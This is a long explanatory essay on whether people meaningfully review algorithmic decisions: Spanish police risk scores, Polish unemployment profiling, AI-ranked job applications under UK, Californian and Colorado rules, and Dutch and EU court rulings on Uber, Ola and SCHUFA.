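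| Rule | Scores too low | Scores too high | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody changes a score | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| The officer may raise or lower scores | 11 | 7 | 18 |
| The officer may only raise scores | 6 | 12 | 18 |

Both override rules give the same total, but the one-way rule leaves far fewer women with too little protection. If missing a danger is four times as bad as overreacting, as in the earlier child protection example, the one-way rule is clearly better.

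The drawback is that scores which are too high stay that way until the next review. In the meantime, police may monitor the man more closely than they need to. This can also leave other women with less protection, because patrols that visit one home can't visit another. If officers raised scores freely without getting more staff, the police might have to spread the same protection more thinly.

So far, the opposite seems more likely. Raising a score creates compulsory work for the police, while accepting it requires nothing further. If an officer's unit can't carry out the required measures, he also has to report this to those who control the resources. The one-way rule prevents careless reductions like the one in the court case, but it gives officers no new reason to raise a score. It also makes the agreement rate harder to interpret, because an officer who thinks a score is too high now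 has to leave it alone.

### Profiling the unemployed in Poland

Polish officials also formally had the final say. In 2014 the labour ministry introduced a system that sorted unemployed people into three groups, called profiles. Niklas explains in *Profiling the unemployed* that job centres had been trying to become more efficient since the financial crisis, partly by giving people more individual advice.

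A clerk asked each person 24 standard questions. The software used the answers to assess how far the person was from the labour market and how ready they were to start or return to work. It then assigned a profile, which determined what help the job centre could offer.

- People with the first profile mainly got help finding vacancies, since the system assumed that they needed little else.
- The second profile gave access to most services, including training and subsidised work.
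- People with the third profile were mostly limited to special programmes for those furthest from work.

About a third of unemployed people got the third profile, which formally excluded them from most employment programmes, according to *Changing social citizenship through information technology*. The way a clerk recorded a few answers could therefore keep someone out of a training course they wanted.

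According to the government's explanation of a later bill, published by the Sejm, the lower house of parliament, the clerk who conducted the interview made the final decision on the profile. But AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* points out that the unemployed person had no right to learn how the system had reached its result, challenge it or demand human intervention, and only the clerk could correct a mistake.

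### Why clerks left the profile alone

Clerks changed the computer's choice in fewer than one in a hundred cases, according to *Profiling the Unemployed in Poland*, a 2015 report by the digital rights group Panoptykon. The Panoptykon Foundation (2016) also criticised the system for its lack of transparency and said its criteria led to discrimination.

According to Panoptykon's research, clerks left the profile unchanged mainly because they had little time to reconsider a result, had to justify any change, and worried about how their supervisors would react. These reasons applied whether or not the profile was right. A clerk who thought that a man in the third profile would benefit from a welding course had to do extra work and take some personal risk to get him one. If she did nothing, he went without the course and had no way to complain about her decision.

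A job centre that adopts software to handle people more quickly is unlikely to give clerks much time to question it. Time pressure may also be a problem in Spain, where Eticas cites research suggesting that officers relied more on VioGén when the pandemic increased their workload. AlgorithmWatch adds that few Spanish police have training in gender-based violence, and that some of those without it follow the result blindly.

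Polish clerks may have disagreed with the profiles more often than the figure shows, because they too recorded the answers themselves and could have interpreted an ambiguous answer to get the profile they wanted.

### The Constitutional Tribunal and the end of the system

Poland's Ombudsman, Rzecznik Praw Obywatelskich (2016), challenged the system before the Constitutional Tribunal, arguing that the law gave unemployed people no adequate way to appeal against their profile. The Ombudsman also argued that Article 34a(3c), which left the details of profiling to a ministerial regulation, violated the constitution's protection of private life and personal data, and its limits on what a minister may regulate.

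On 6 June 2018 the Tribunal held that Article 34a(3c) was unconstitutional (Trybunał Konstytucyjny, *The management of assistance intended for the unemployed*, 2018). In a separate, unanimous order, it told parliament and the minister that they needed to fill gaps in the procedure for assigning profiles.

The government abandoned profiling after five years, though it could have tried to keep it with a better legal basis and a right of appeal. Flaszyńska (2020) attributes the decision mainly to the ruling and to an evaluation in the job centres. The ruling didn't decide whether clerks had been too passive. It helped unemployed people more than the clerks' power to override had, though someone denied training in 2014 had to wait years for the ruling.

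### Good scores or idle reviewers

Some evidence suggests that VioGén's scores are usually right. Interior Ministry figures in the New York Times investigation show that roughly 8 percent of women rated at negligible risk and 14 percent of those rated at low risk reported further harm. The VioGén team also tested an earlier questionnaire on 7,147 new cases and found that it predicted repeat violence. But Eticas objects that people who helped develop the system did most of the studies of it. Police protection also makes the scores harder to test, because a high score may look wrong when the police have prevented an attack.

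Combined with the 2021 shares, the ministry's percentages imply that between nine and ten of every 100 women assessed were placed in the bottom two levels and then harmed again. If officers changed only five scores in 100, they couldn't have caught all of these cases, even if every change was a correct increase. This doesn't prove that they were careless. A woman with an accurately estimated 14 percent chance of further violence may still suffer it, and the officer may have had no information to justify a higher score.

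A better test would compare women with the same automatic score. If the women whose scores were raised by officers suffered more violence than the rest despite extra protection, the officers had probably recognised danger that the software missed. Reviewers could also read a sample of unchanged low-risk files, without knowing what happened next, and look for warning signs outside the questionnaire. If they often found some, the officers had missed reasons to raise the scores. If officers raised fewer scores on busy days, workload was probably affecting their decisions, since the women who report violence on those days are unlikely to be safer.

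There is less reason to assume that the profiles in Poland were good. Mazur's case study found discrepancies between the law and the algorithm meant to apply it. Sztandar-Sztanderska, Kotnarowski and Zieleńska, in *Czy algorytmy wprowadzają w błąd?*, point out that restricted access to such algorithms makes it hard to judge their credibility. Both points, together with the clerks' own reasons, make weak review the more likely explanation, but they don't show how many profiles were wrong.

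The simplest way to find out would have been to ask some clerks to choose a profile after the interview, before seeing the computer's choice. If they had chosen the same profile as the computer 99 times out of 100, the low override rate would have reflected real agreement. If they had chosen a different one in 20 cases out of 100 but overridden the computer in only one, the computer's choice would have replaced theirs in the other 19.

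Even if officials really agreed with the profiles, that wouldn't prove the profiles helped people. Someone excluded from training might stay unemployed for lack of it, which would make the third profile look accurate. To test that, job centres would have needed to offer training to a randomly chosen group of people with the third profile and see whether more of them found work than the rest.

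## Hiring and firing: rankings, human review and the right to opt out

Spanish police officers and Polish clerks rarely changed a score, but they at least questioned the person it concerned. Recruiters often make their first selection without speaking to any applicants. Software scores the applications, and a recruiter works down the list from the top until she has enough people to interview. She can override the score of any application she reads, but she doesn't read those further down the list, so she can't judge whether their scores are right.

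### The applications nobody opens

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, talked to more than 30 employers about such tools for its report *Recruitment rewired* (2026). According to the chapter *Key findings*, employers mostly use the tools early in the process, for jobs that attract many applicants or for young people with short CVs. Some tools score CVs and written answers. Others rate people on games and psychometric tests, or predict their personality from how they speak in a video interview. One company receives about 10,000 applications for 100 apprentice and graduate roles, and gives a personality test to everyone who meets the basic requirements.

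Even at one minute each, one person would need about 167 hours to read 10,000 applications. Suppose a recruiter reads only the 500 that the software scores highest, which takes a little over eight hours. Suppose also that 1,000 of the applicants would do the job well, and 300 of them are in that 500.

| | Would do the job well | Would not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 500, which the recruiter reads | 300 | 200 | 500 |
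| The rest, which nobody reads | 700 | 8,800 | 9,500 |

The software has done quite well, since 60 percent of its shortlist is suitable, compared with 10 percent of all applicants. If the recruiter is a perfect judge, she will reject the 200 unsuitable people on the shortlist. Her override rate for the applications she reads will be 40 percent, which looks like vigorous oversight. But she won't have corrected any of the 700 wrong rejections.

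The employer has little reason to mind, because it needed 100 people and found 300. The suitable applicants below the line lose out, and nobody learns who they were or, as with jailed defendants, how they would have done. An employer that wanted to know what its software was discarding could read a random sample of the rejected applications. A hundred would take less than two hours to read and, in this example, would include about seven suitable people. This would not help most of the 700. A larger sample could show whether one group was losing out more than others.

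Some employers also ask yes-or-no "kill questions", such as whether the applicant has the right to work in the UK, and automatically reject applicants based on their answers. The ICO doesn't count the result as a decision, because the software applies a fixed rule without evaluating anybody. That reasoning makes sense for the right to work but is less convincing for a qualification that the employer merely considers a requirement, because a capable applicant without it is rejected just as finally as one with a low score.

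### Choosing from five CVs with a biased adviser

Applicants who do reach the recruiter depend on her to form her own judgement of them. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) tested whether people form their own judgements when AI recommendations favour one race. They recruited American adults online and analysed the choices of 528 participants. In each round, participants read a job description and five CVs, and had four minutes to choose three people to interview.

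Two of the candidates were white men and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic men. The researchers gave these four candidates work histories that other people had rated as similar in quality. The fifth candidate's experience was for a different job, and the researchers discarded any round in which someone picked him. Each remaining selection of three therefore had either two white candidates and one non-white candidate, or the reverse.

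Participants did the first round without advice. In later rounds, they saw simulated AI recommendations that were even, moderately biased or severely biased. The researchers based the moderate level on the bias towards white candidates' CVs that they measured in three real language models. They also reversed the bias for some participants. The table gives the results for well-paid jobs such as construction manager.

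| Recommendations | How often the AI favoured white candidates | How often participants chose two white candidates |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Even | 50% | 49% |
| Moderate bias towards white candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Severe bias towards white candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Moderate bias towards non-white candidates | 26% | 25% |
| Severe bias towards non-white candidates | 0% | 9% |

Participants had to choose three of the four qualified people, so at least one non-white candidate always got an interview. The 90 percent figure is therefore not the share of places that went to white candidates. Without advice, each qualified candidate had about a 75 percent chance of an interview. When the AI recommended only white candidates, the chance rose to about 95 percent for a white candidate and fell to about 55 percent for a non-white candidate. That is still a large effect, given that the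 recommendation contained no information about who was better.

In a single round, following the advice wasn't obviously a mistake, because the candidates were about equally good and someone who thinks a recommendation might mean something can reasonably use it to break a tie. The harm comes from breaking every tie the same way. Participants saw only three rounds of advice. A recruiter who saw hundreds might notice the pattern, but she might also have less time for each CV and more trust in software her employer had bought.

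Doubting the AI's advice didn't reliably stop people from following it. Participants who called the recommendations poor still shifted their choices by about 45 percentage points when the AI recommended only non-white candidates for well-paid jobs. Hiring experience made no detectable difference. Some participants first took an implicit association test, which measures how quickly people link racial groups with high or low status and is similar to tests used in workplace bias training. These participants chose candidates who didn't fit the stereotype for the job about 13 percent more often, but none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant, so this is weak evidence for relying on training.

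Kyra Wilson, the lead author, told the University of Washington (2025) that "unless bias is obvious, people were perfectly willing to accept the AI's biases." She also mentioned a survey in which 80 percent of organisations with AI hiring tools said they don't reject anyone without human review. If their reviewers behave like her participants, they will accept much of the software's bias.

### Managers who overruled a hiring test

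*Discretion in Hiring* (2018), by the economists Mitchell Hoffman, Lisa Kahn and Danielle Li, found that managers did worse when they overrode a hiring test more often. The study covered 15 companies that had introduced a computerised test for low-skilled service jobs. The test rated applicants green, yellow or red, from most to least promising. Managers could still hire whomever they liked, and they sometimes took a yellow applicant when a green one was available.

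After the companies introduced the test, new employees stayed about 15 percent longer. But among managers with similar applicants, those who made more exceptions hired people who left sooner. Green applicants whom a manager had first passed over and later hired stayed longer than the yellow applicants hired ahead of them. This comparison partly avoids the problem that nobody knows how a rejected applicant would have done.

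The result resembles the one for bail judges in the mid-Atlantic city. It is an average, so some managers may have had good reasons for some of their exceptions. Staying in a job also isn't the same as doing it well, and the test was much simpler than today's tools.

The managers Hoffman, Kahn and Li studied would have done better to follow the test more often, while Wilson's participants followed advice they should have ignored. A recruiter can't tell from a score alone whether to follow it. Her employer has to find out by comparing scores with how people later perform and tracking whom the tool rejects. The ICO found that only a few of the employers it spoke to regularly reviewed outcomes for bias.

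### When a click doesn't count as a decision

UK law used to prohibit most significant decisions made by software alone. Since 5 February 2026, according to the law firm Kingsley Napley (2026), employers may use such decisions, subject to safeguards and a right to challenge them. The safeguards apply only if no human is meaningfully involved, so what counts as meaningful involvement matters a great deal.

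Most employers told the ICO that their tools only supported decisions, because a hiring manager looked at the scores and selected people by hand. The ICO concluded that many were probably making solely automated decisions. Under the test in the ICO's chapter *Meaningful human involvement*, a person must be able to really influence the decision before it takes effect, and must have the authority, discretion and competence to change it. Someone who simply applies the software's result doesn't meet this test, even if she clicks "reject" herself.

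In the ICO's case study, a tool labels candidates red, amber or green. The manager has been trained to review everyone, but she concentrates on the greens, looks at some of the ambers and glances at the reds before rejecting them. The ICO says she has rubber-stamped the reds' rejections. The label can therefore determine whether a candidate gets a human decision.

An employer can fix this by having someone weigh every candidate's scores, answers and CV, or it can accept that the software is deciding and provide the safeguards. Having people choose the software's settings isn't enough, because they do so long before anyone applies. Many employers already had procedures for contesting a hiring decision, which the ICO calls a good basis. But they didn't think the software was making decisions, so they didn't tell applicants that it was. An applicant who believes a manager read her answers has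 little reason to ask for human review.

The ICO says its report is neither an audit nor an investigation. The employers volunteered, so they may well be more careful than average, and the ICO didn't look for applicants who had suffered harm. Its findings therefore can't show how common the problem is. The ICO also cites a survey of 1,000 British recruitment and HR professionals by Zinc, a background-checking company, in which 37 percent reported fully automated rejections. That is higher than the roughly 20 percent in Wilson's American survey, though a difference in wording could explain the gap.

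Employers don't yet have the complete rules. The ICO's draft guidance was open for consultation until 29 May 2026, according to Dechert's *UK Data Regulator Calls For Review Of Automated Recruitment* (2026), and Legal 500's *AI Agents And UK Data Protection Law* (2026) describes a statutory code on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming.

Spain's data protection agency, the AEPD, went further and formally warned a company that planned to rank CVs by software, although the company said that a human would always make the final decision. Mondaq's *AEPD Warns On Use Of AI In Recruitment* reports that the warning came before the company introduced the tool. The human must be able to assess the score critically and reach a conclusion that the score hasn't determined in advance. Most of Wilson's participants would probably have failed that standard, even though they had the CVs and full authority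 to choose.

### One applicant under California's rules

From 1 January 2027, many businesses in California must follow new privacy regulations when software makes significant decisions about people, including decisions to hire, promote, discipline or dismiss them. The regulations apply if the software replaces human decision-making or substantially replaces it, which means that the business uses the output without human involvement. To count as involved, a person must meet three conditions:

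1. She knows how to interpret the software's output and use it to make the decision.
2. She reviews and analyses the output, along with any other information relevant to the decision.
3. She has the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis.

Suppose Ruth, who is 54, applies to manage the front desk of a hotel in Sacramento. The hotel chain's software ranks her 640th of 2,000 applicants, and a recruiter reads the top 100 applications. The recruiter may meet all three conditions for the people she reads about, but she fails the second for Ruth, whose information she hasn't analysed. The software's ranking kept Ruth's application out of the top 100. The chain could argue that the recruiter made a human decision when she stopped there, but she decided only how many applications to read.

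If the regulations apply, the chain must notify Ruth before it uses the software. National Law Review's *Deadline Approaches for Complying With California Rules on Automated Decision-making Technology* lists what the notice must describe, which is the purpose of the software, the kinds of personal information it uses, any human role in the decision, and how to opt out or which exception applies. Ruth's options then depend on how the chain has chosen to comply.

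- It can let her opt out. The chain then has to consider her application without the software.
- It can offer an appeal to a human reviewer with the authority to overturn the decision. In that case it doesn't have to let her opt out.
- It can rely on a separate exception for hiring, which applies if it uses the software only to assess how well applicants would perform at work, and if the software works for that purpose and doesn't unlawfully discriminate. It then owes her neither an opt-out nor an appeal.

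The appeal exception replaces the right to opt out with a right to contest the decision. An opt-out would let Ruth refuse the ranking before it affects her, without giving reasons. If she can only appeal, she has to accept the ranking, wait for a rejection and then persuade someone to reverse it, and by then the hotel may have filled the job.

Appeals also take the employer much less work. If one in 20 of the 1,900 unreviewed applicants appeals, the reviewer has 95 applications to read. These won't necessarily be the 95 best, since people who appeal may just be more confident or have more free time.

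Ruth might still do better with an appeal, which guarantees that someone will look at her particular case and lets her point out what the software missed. If she opts out, the recruiter might read her application only after the ranked ones, or suspect her of having something to hide. An opt-out is valuable only if the human process that replaces the software is fair.

The hiring exception could matter more to applicants than the appeal exception, because it lets an employer offer neither an opt-out nor an appeal. The employer has to be able to show that its software works, but it is also the first to judge whether it does. Ruth couldn't dispute that judgment without data on how the software treated other applicants.

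After the decision, Ruth can still ask how the software used her information to produce its output, and how the chain used that output. Suppose she learns that the software gave her a low score because it read two overlapping jobs as a gap in employment. She could correct the error and apply again, but she would have no right under the hiring exception to have anyone reconsider the first decision.

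### Colorado's right to a review

Colorado's new law, the General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, also starts on 1 January 2027. It replaces a stricter 2024 act and drops that act's extensive risk-management and impact-assessment requirements, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). The new law contains no right to opt out, but it covers more decisions than California's privacy rules.

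Colorado's law applies whenever the software's output is more than a trivial factor in a decision and affects the outcome, for example by ranking or scoring people. Even careful human review doesn't exempt the tool, so employers can't avoid the law's requirements by claiming that a manager was involved, as many UK employers did.

If Ruth, as a Colorado resident, applied for the same job in Denver, the chain would have to post a clear notice that it uses the software. Within 30 days of rejecting her, it would have to describe the decision and the software's role in plain language, and tell her how to request more information, such as the name of the tool and the sources of its data. She could then ask for two things:

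- She could correct factual mistakes in her data, such as a wrong employment date. The law doesn't require the employer to correct opinions, predictions or scores. If the software rated her "adaptability" at 3 out of 10, she couldn't demand a 7, though she could ask for a review of the decision.
- She could ask for a human to review and reconsider the decision. The reviewer must have training and the authority to override the result, must consider the available primary evidence, and must not default to the software's output.

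Someone who read only Ruth's score would fail that standard, because her CV is primary evidence. But the employer has to offer the review only "to the extent commercially reasonable", a phrase the law doesn't define. If 500 rejected applicants asked for reviews, a company might say it couldn't reasonably do them all. The state's attorney general has to write rules on correction and review by 1 January 2027, and those rules could determine how many people get a review.

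### Dismissal

An employee has more to lose from a wrong score than an applicant, and the employer has much more information to check it against. California's governor signed SB 947, which supporters call the No Robo Bosses Act, on 30 September 2026. According to CDF Labor Law's *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026), the law prohibits employers from disciplining or dismissing workers solely on the basis of an automated system. An employer that relies primarily on such a system must notify the worker, give access to data and have a human review the decision. These requirements start on 1 July 2027.

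According to a California Legislature analysis of an earlier version, the reviewer would investigate independently and look for supporting evidence, such as the worker's output, personnel file, supervisors' evaluations or interviews with witnesses. If she couldn't corroborate the software's output, or found it inaccurate or misleading, the employer couldn't use it against the worker.

Suppose Ruth gets the hotel job and the software later flags her for slow check-ins, which happened because two colleagues were ill for a month. Under the earlier version, someone would have to look into this before the hotel could dismiss her mainly because of that flag. If nobody did, she would keep her job, whereas the same inaction left her rejected as an applicant. SB 947 therefore protects workers more strongly than an appeal does, because they don't have to start the process or even know that the software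 has made a mistake.

However, a reviewer who looks for support for the software's output will probably find some, much as caseworkers in Douglas County accepted a score without question when it matched their own view. The evidence may also not be independent. If Ruth's supervisor wrote a critical evaluation after seeing the software's figures, the evaluation would seem to confirm the figures but would only repeat them. A reviewer would do better to ask what else could explain the figures before looking for evidence that supports them.

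An employer might also argue that it used the software but didn't primarily rely on it. The office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, the bill's sponsor, described the law more broadly, as requiring human oversight and verification when employers use automated systems to *assist* in dismissals. If courts read "primarily" narrowly, the law will cover fewer dismissals than that description suggests.

The hiring exception in California's privacy rules doesn't cover dismissals, so an employer that lets software decide whom to dismiss must normally offer workers an opt-out or an appeal. Colorado's law also covers dismissals, and gives workers the same rights to correction and review as applicants have.

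| | California privacy rules | Colorado SB 26-189 | California SB 947 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employment decisions covered | Hiring, promotion, discipline, dismissal and others | Hiring, pay, dismissal and others | Discipline and dismissal |
| When the main duties apply | Software decides without human involvement | Software affects the outcome | Employer relies primarily on software |
| What the person gets | Notice, an explanation and, unless the hiring or work-allocation exception applies, an opt-out or appeal | Notice, an explanation, correction, and human review where commercially reasonable | Human review of the employer's decision, notice and access to data |
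| Start date | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 | 1 July 2027 |

### The employers' case

Employers told the ICO that automated recruitment had made hiring faster, and that the candidates who reached the final stages did better and stayed longer. These are the employers' own reports, but Hoffman, Kahn and Li also found a gain in retention. The tools may also help people with little experience. The company with 10,000 applicants believes its test lets recruiters fairly assess applicants with little on their CVs.

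Employers mainly object that careful review of every application would cancel the saving that justified the software. If a company hires 100 people from 10,000 applications, reading each application for one minute takes 167 hours in total, or 1 hour 40 minutes per hire, which a large company could manage. But a reviewer can hardly weigh scores, answers and a CV in one minute, and spending ten minutes on each application would take nearly 17 hours per hire. The objection is therefore reasonable against a duty to review everyone properly, but much weaker against a duty to review only those who ask.

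Opt-outs can also make applicants harder to compare. If 1,900 applicants have a score and 100 don't, the recruiter has assessed the two groups in different ways and may treat one more leniently than the other. An employer could avoid this by having a recruiter assess the final candidates from both groups without seeing any scores.

Employers can also point out that human screening has a poor record. Wilson and colleagues cite a 2004 American field experiment in which CVs with white-sounding names received 50 percent more callbacks than those with Black-sounding names. Their participants chose candidates of different races evenly without AI advice, but they were volunteers in a study, and the CVs stated the race of non-white candidates. Replacing a biased tool with an unmonitored human may not help Ruth, though a tool can repeat one bias across thousands of applications.

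Some employers also consider these laws too broad. In October 2025, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an earlier bill by McNerney, saying it imposed notification requirements on businesses using even innocuous tools. SB 947 is narrower. It concentrates on discipline and dismissal, so it doesn't protect workers when software decides their shifts or rejects their job applications.

### Who enforces the rules

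Workers have more reason to complain about enforcement than about the rights themselves. In Colorado, only the attorney general can enforce the new law, so Ruth can't sue the hotel for refusing her a review. If a violation can be fixed, he must usually give the company 60 days to fix it before going to court, unless the company broke the law knowingly or repeatedly. The act gives the state's law department $46,190 for the first financial year, on the assumption that the department will need the equivalent of 0.4 full-time employees.

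The attorney general and a specialised agency enforce California's privacy rules, with fines of up to $2,633 per violation, or $7,988 if the violation is intentional. If the hotel chain failed to notify 1,900 applicants and each counted as a separate violation, the maximum would be about $5 million even without intent. These fines are large enough to matter, but violations are hard to detect because an applicant who received no notice doesn't know that she has anything to report.

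SB 947 had better prospects in this respect, at least in the version that another California Legislature (2026) analysis describes. It let the state's Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors enforce it, allowed civil actions, and protected workers from retaliation for using their rights. The California Federation of Labor Unions sponsored the bill. Dismissed workers also know they have lost their jobs, and may have a union to help them find out why.

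Rejected applicants can still sue for discrimination under older laws. The most important test so far is *Mobley v. Workday*. Derek Mobley, a Black, disabled man in his 40s, sued the software company Workday in February 2023, claiming that the screening tools it supplies to employers had discriminated against him. In 2024 a federal court in California let the case continue on the theory that Workday acts as an agent of those employers. Under that theory, an applicant rejected by many companies that use the same supplier could sue the supplier instead of each company.

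In May 2025 the court allowed a nationwide collective action by applicants aged 40 and over. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) reports that Mobley had met the "low bar" for this stage by alleging that Workday had a unified policy of using its recommendation system to score, sort, rank or screen applicants. According to KCCR, people who might have been affected had until 7 March 2026 to join.

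According to HR Dive, Workday argued in January 2026 that the federal age discrimination law doesn't protect job applicants from disparate impact, where a neutral practice harms one group more than others. The court refused to dismiss the age claims. Protection from disparate impact matters for rankings because a system can push older people down the list without anyone intending it, and Ruth would find it almost impossible to prove intent.

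People of Color in Tech's *California Judge Allows Discrimination Claims To Proceed* (2026) reports that in June the judge also let claims under California law continue. Workday had argued that the state's law doesn't cover people outside California who apply for jobs outside the state, but the judge held that the law could apply to conduct at the company's California headquarters.

No court has yet decided whether Workday's software discriminated against anyone. If Ruth asks for a review, she may learn why the software placed her at number 640, but she won't learn whether it also placed thousands of other people over 40 too low. The lawsuit could reveal that, because a court can order a company to hand over the records needed to compare their applications with those of younger people.

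## Drivers against Uber and Ola: contesting an automated decision in Europe

Unlike a rejected applicant such as Ruth, a driver who works through an app can lose his existing income overnight if the company deactivates his account. European drivers can contest this under data protection law, and some took Uber and its rival Ola to court in Amsterdam. To dispute a decision, they first had to find out what the companies' software had based it on.

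### A message about fraud

WageIndicator's *April 2023*, a summary of one of the appeals, reports that a group of Uber drivers received a notice that Uber had deactivated their accounts because they had broken its terms by committing fraud. The drivers had no personal contact with Uber and lost a significant part of their income.

Fraud on a ride-hailing app can include faking a location, lending an account to someone else, or accepting trips and cancelling them to collect the fee. An innocent driver needs different evidence to rebut each accusation. If the notice doesn't specify which one he faces, he can only reply that he did nothing wrong.

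The App Drivers & Couriers Union (ADCU), a British union, brought a claim on behalf of former Uber drivers, according to Ropes & Gray's *Uber challenged over alleged use of automated decision making*. The union filed it in a Dutch court because Uber's data operations are based in the Netherlands. One group of drivers soon won an order for Uber to restore their accounts within a week, UK Human Rights Blog's *Amsterdam Court orders reinstatement of Uber drivers dismissed by algorithm* (2021) reports. But Uber hadn't appeared in court, so the judgment established little about how the company decided to deactivate drivers' accounts.

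Other drivers asked for the data that Uber and Ola held on them, and for an explanation of how the software used it. Their cases went to appeal and had much more influence.

### Article 22, clause by clause

The drivers relied on Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law. The article gives people a right to be free of decisions that software makes alone, for example by profiling them, if those decisions affect them legally or in a similarly significant way. Suppose Marek drives for a ride-hailing company in Rotterdam, and its software flags him for fraud.

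- *Based solely on automated processing.* Marek is covered if the software closed his account by itself, or if an employee approved the closure without really considering it. If an employee investigated and made up her own mind, Article 22 doesn't apply, even if she got it wrong.
- *Legal or similarly significant effects.* Ending Marek's contract is a legal effect. Cutting off most of his income would be significant enough even if the contract formally continued.
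- *The exceptions.* Software may still decide alone if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. The company might argue that it can't run a safe service without automatic fraud checks.
- *The safeguards.* If the company relies on the contract or on consent, Marek has the right to have a human intervene, to give his side and to contest the decision. If it relies on a law, that law must contain suitable safeguards.

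Stricter limits apply to decisions that use sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity.

Although Article 22 is worded as a right, the EU Court of Justice reads it as a prohibition, so companies must obey it even if nobody objects. On paper this makes it stronger than the American opt-outs, which people have to exercise themselves. But if a company adds a genuine human reviewer, the article no longer applies, and neither does the duty to hear Marek's side. Many disputes are therefore about whether the reviewer was genuine.

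### Getting the data and correcting it

Under Article 15, Marek can ask for a copy of his personal data, and the company normally has a month to reply. If the company made a decision covered by Article 22, he is also entitled to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Under Article 16, he can have inaccurate data corrected and incomplete data completed. If the company has shared the data, it must tell the recipients about the correction unless that is impossible or takes disproportionate effort.

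Tinder users can delete a mistaken insight because the company chose to allow it, whereas Marek has a legal right to demand a correction. In Marek's case, which is invented, the software closes any account that reaches 70 points.

| What the software counted | Points at first | Points after correction |
|---|---|---|
| Cancelled trips, 4 points each | 36 (nine trips) | 24 (six trips) |
| Phone's location didn't match the route | 30 | 30 |
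| New phone | 10 | 10 |
| Total | 76 | 64 |

Marek discovers that in three of the nine cancellations, the passenger never turned up. Correcting that entry alone takes him below the limit. The location mismatch is harder to resolve. If his phone lost its signal in a tunnel, the record of what it transmitted may be accurate, and his complaint is about what the software inferred from it. A correction won't help him there, so he has to contest the decision.

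The driver may still have to contest the decision, because Article 16 obliges the company to correct the entry but doesn't expressly oblige it to reconsider a decision it based on the old one.

### What the Amsterdam court decided in 2023

The drivers had mixed results at first. In March 2021 the Amsterdam District Court decided two cases that drivers had brought against Uber and one against Ola. It required Ola to explain the logic behind a fully automated decision. No Dutch court had recognised a right to such an explanation before (van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2021). But the court accepted Uber's claim that people, not software, had decided to deactivate the drivers.

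On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal largely granted the drivers' requests for information in three judgments (Metikoš, 2023, *Leg het me nog één keer uit*). The court found that the companies' software made automated decisions when it assigned rides, calculated fares, rated drivers, gave them fraud probability scores and deactivated them for suspected fraud. Including ride assignment makes sense because the same software assigns every ride. Missing one fare hardly affects a driver significantly, but over a month the software has a large influence on what the driver earns.

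Uber argued that its deactivations weren't solely automated. Its software flagged suspicious accounts, but a specialist team in Kraków, Poland, then investigated them, and two employees had to agree before Uber closed one. The Court of Appeal wasn't persuaded, because Uber hadn't made clear what qualifications and knowledge these employees had, and they hadn't heard the drivers before deciding. On that evidence, the court found their involvement not much more than a "purely symbolic act". *Uber judgment*, a commentary by the law firm BDK Advokati, treats the ruling as guidance on what genuine human involvement should include. The UK regulator has since applied a similar test to recruiters.

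Requiring two people to agree helps only if they can find something the software missed. In Skitka's simulated flights, adding a second crew member didn't reduce errors. Two employees who look at the same data will often make the same mistake, but they could learn about the passengers who never turned up by phoning Marek.

The court found that Uber hadn't shown that the employees in Kraków did more than confirm what the software had flagged. It didn't find that they were careless, so a company with good reviewers could also lose if it kept poor records. That seems fair, because only the company knows what its reviewers did, and a driver can't prove that nobody thought about his case.

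The companies had to tell the drivers which main factors had led to the decisions and how much each counted, in enough detail for the drivers to understand and check the result. Uber and Ola objected that this would expose trade secrets. According to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023), the court held that trade secrets can't justify withholding information relevant to explaining an algorithmic decision.

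The companies do have a legitimate worry about fraud. A driver who knows that accounts close at 70 points can cheat until he reaches 69. A company can limit this risk by explaining a particular decision to the driver concerned instead of publishing its full scoring system, although drivers can still share what they are told.

Uber didn't comply with the order. In October 2023, a court ordered it to pay the drivers €584,000 in penalties, plus €4,000 for each further day of delay, according to Eurofound. The judge suspected that Uber might be deliberately withholding information to avoid giving an "insight into its business and revenue model", according to Silicon Republic's *Uber fined for failing to explain AI firing of drivers*. In January 2024, the Dutch data protection authority separately fined Uber €10 million, partly for making it unnecessarily complicated for drivers to request their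 data.

The penalty case concerned just two drivers, one from Portugal and one from the United Kingdom. A union and a specialist campaign group, Worker Info Exchange, supported them, but they still spent years in court to get an explanation. Few drivers could do that alone, and most would need another job long before the case ended.

### A score that counts as a decision

Uber ran both the software and the team that reviewed its results. Often, though, one company produces a score and another acts on it, so each can say the other is responsible. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave a woman a poor score, and a bank refused her a loan. When she asked how it had calculated the score, SCHUFA claimed trade secrecy and described its method only in general terms. It also argued that it merely informed lenders, who made the decisions.

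In December 2023 the Court of Justice held that producing such a score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, perform or end a contract. The Court reasoned that the law would otherwise leave a gap, because SCHUFA wouldn't have to explain the score if it hadn't refused the loan, and the bank couldn't explain a score it hadn't calculated.

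The way a recipient uses a recommendation about a person can therefore make it a decision in law. The ruling doesn't prohibit credit scores, but a score that falls under Article 22 is allowed only under one of the article's exceptions, with the safeguards that come with it.

The Court gave no figure for how strongly a lender must rely on the score. The German court had found that a low score led to refusal in almost all cases. A bank that refuses 98 of every 100 applicants with low scores would probably fall within the ruling, while one that refuses 60 could reasonably argue that it decides for itself. The Polish job centres, where clerks changed the profile in fewer than one case in 100, are much closer to the first bank. Since a high rate of agreement doesn't prove reliance, a court would also have to look at how the bank's staff reach their decisions.

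If a platform buys fraud scores from another company, SCHUFA may allow a driver to demand an explanation from the supplier. How much the ruling adds is less certain when the platform calculates the score itself. Marek could argue that employees who nearly always confirm a fraud score draw strongly on it. The platform could answer that the Court was closing a gap that arises when one business calculates a score and another acts on it, and that no such gap exists when one business does both.

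### What an explanation has to contain

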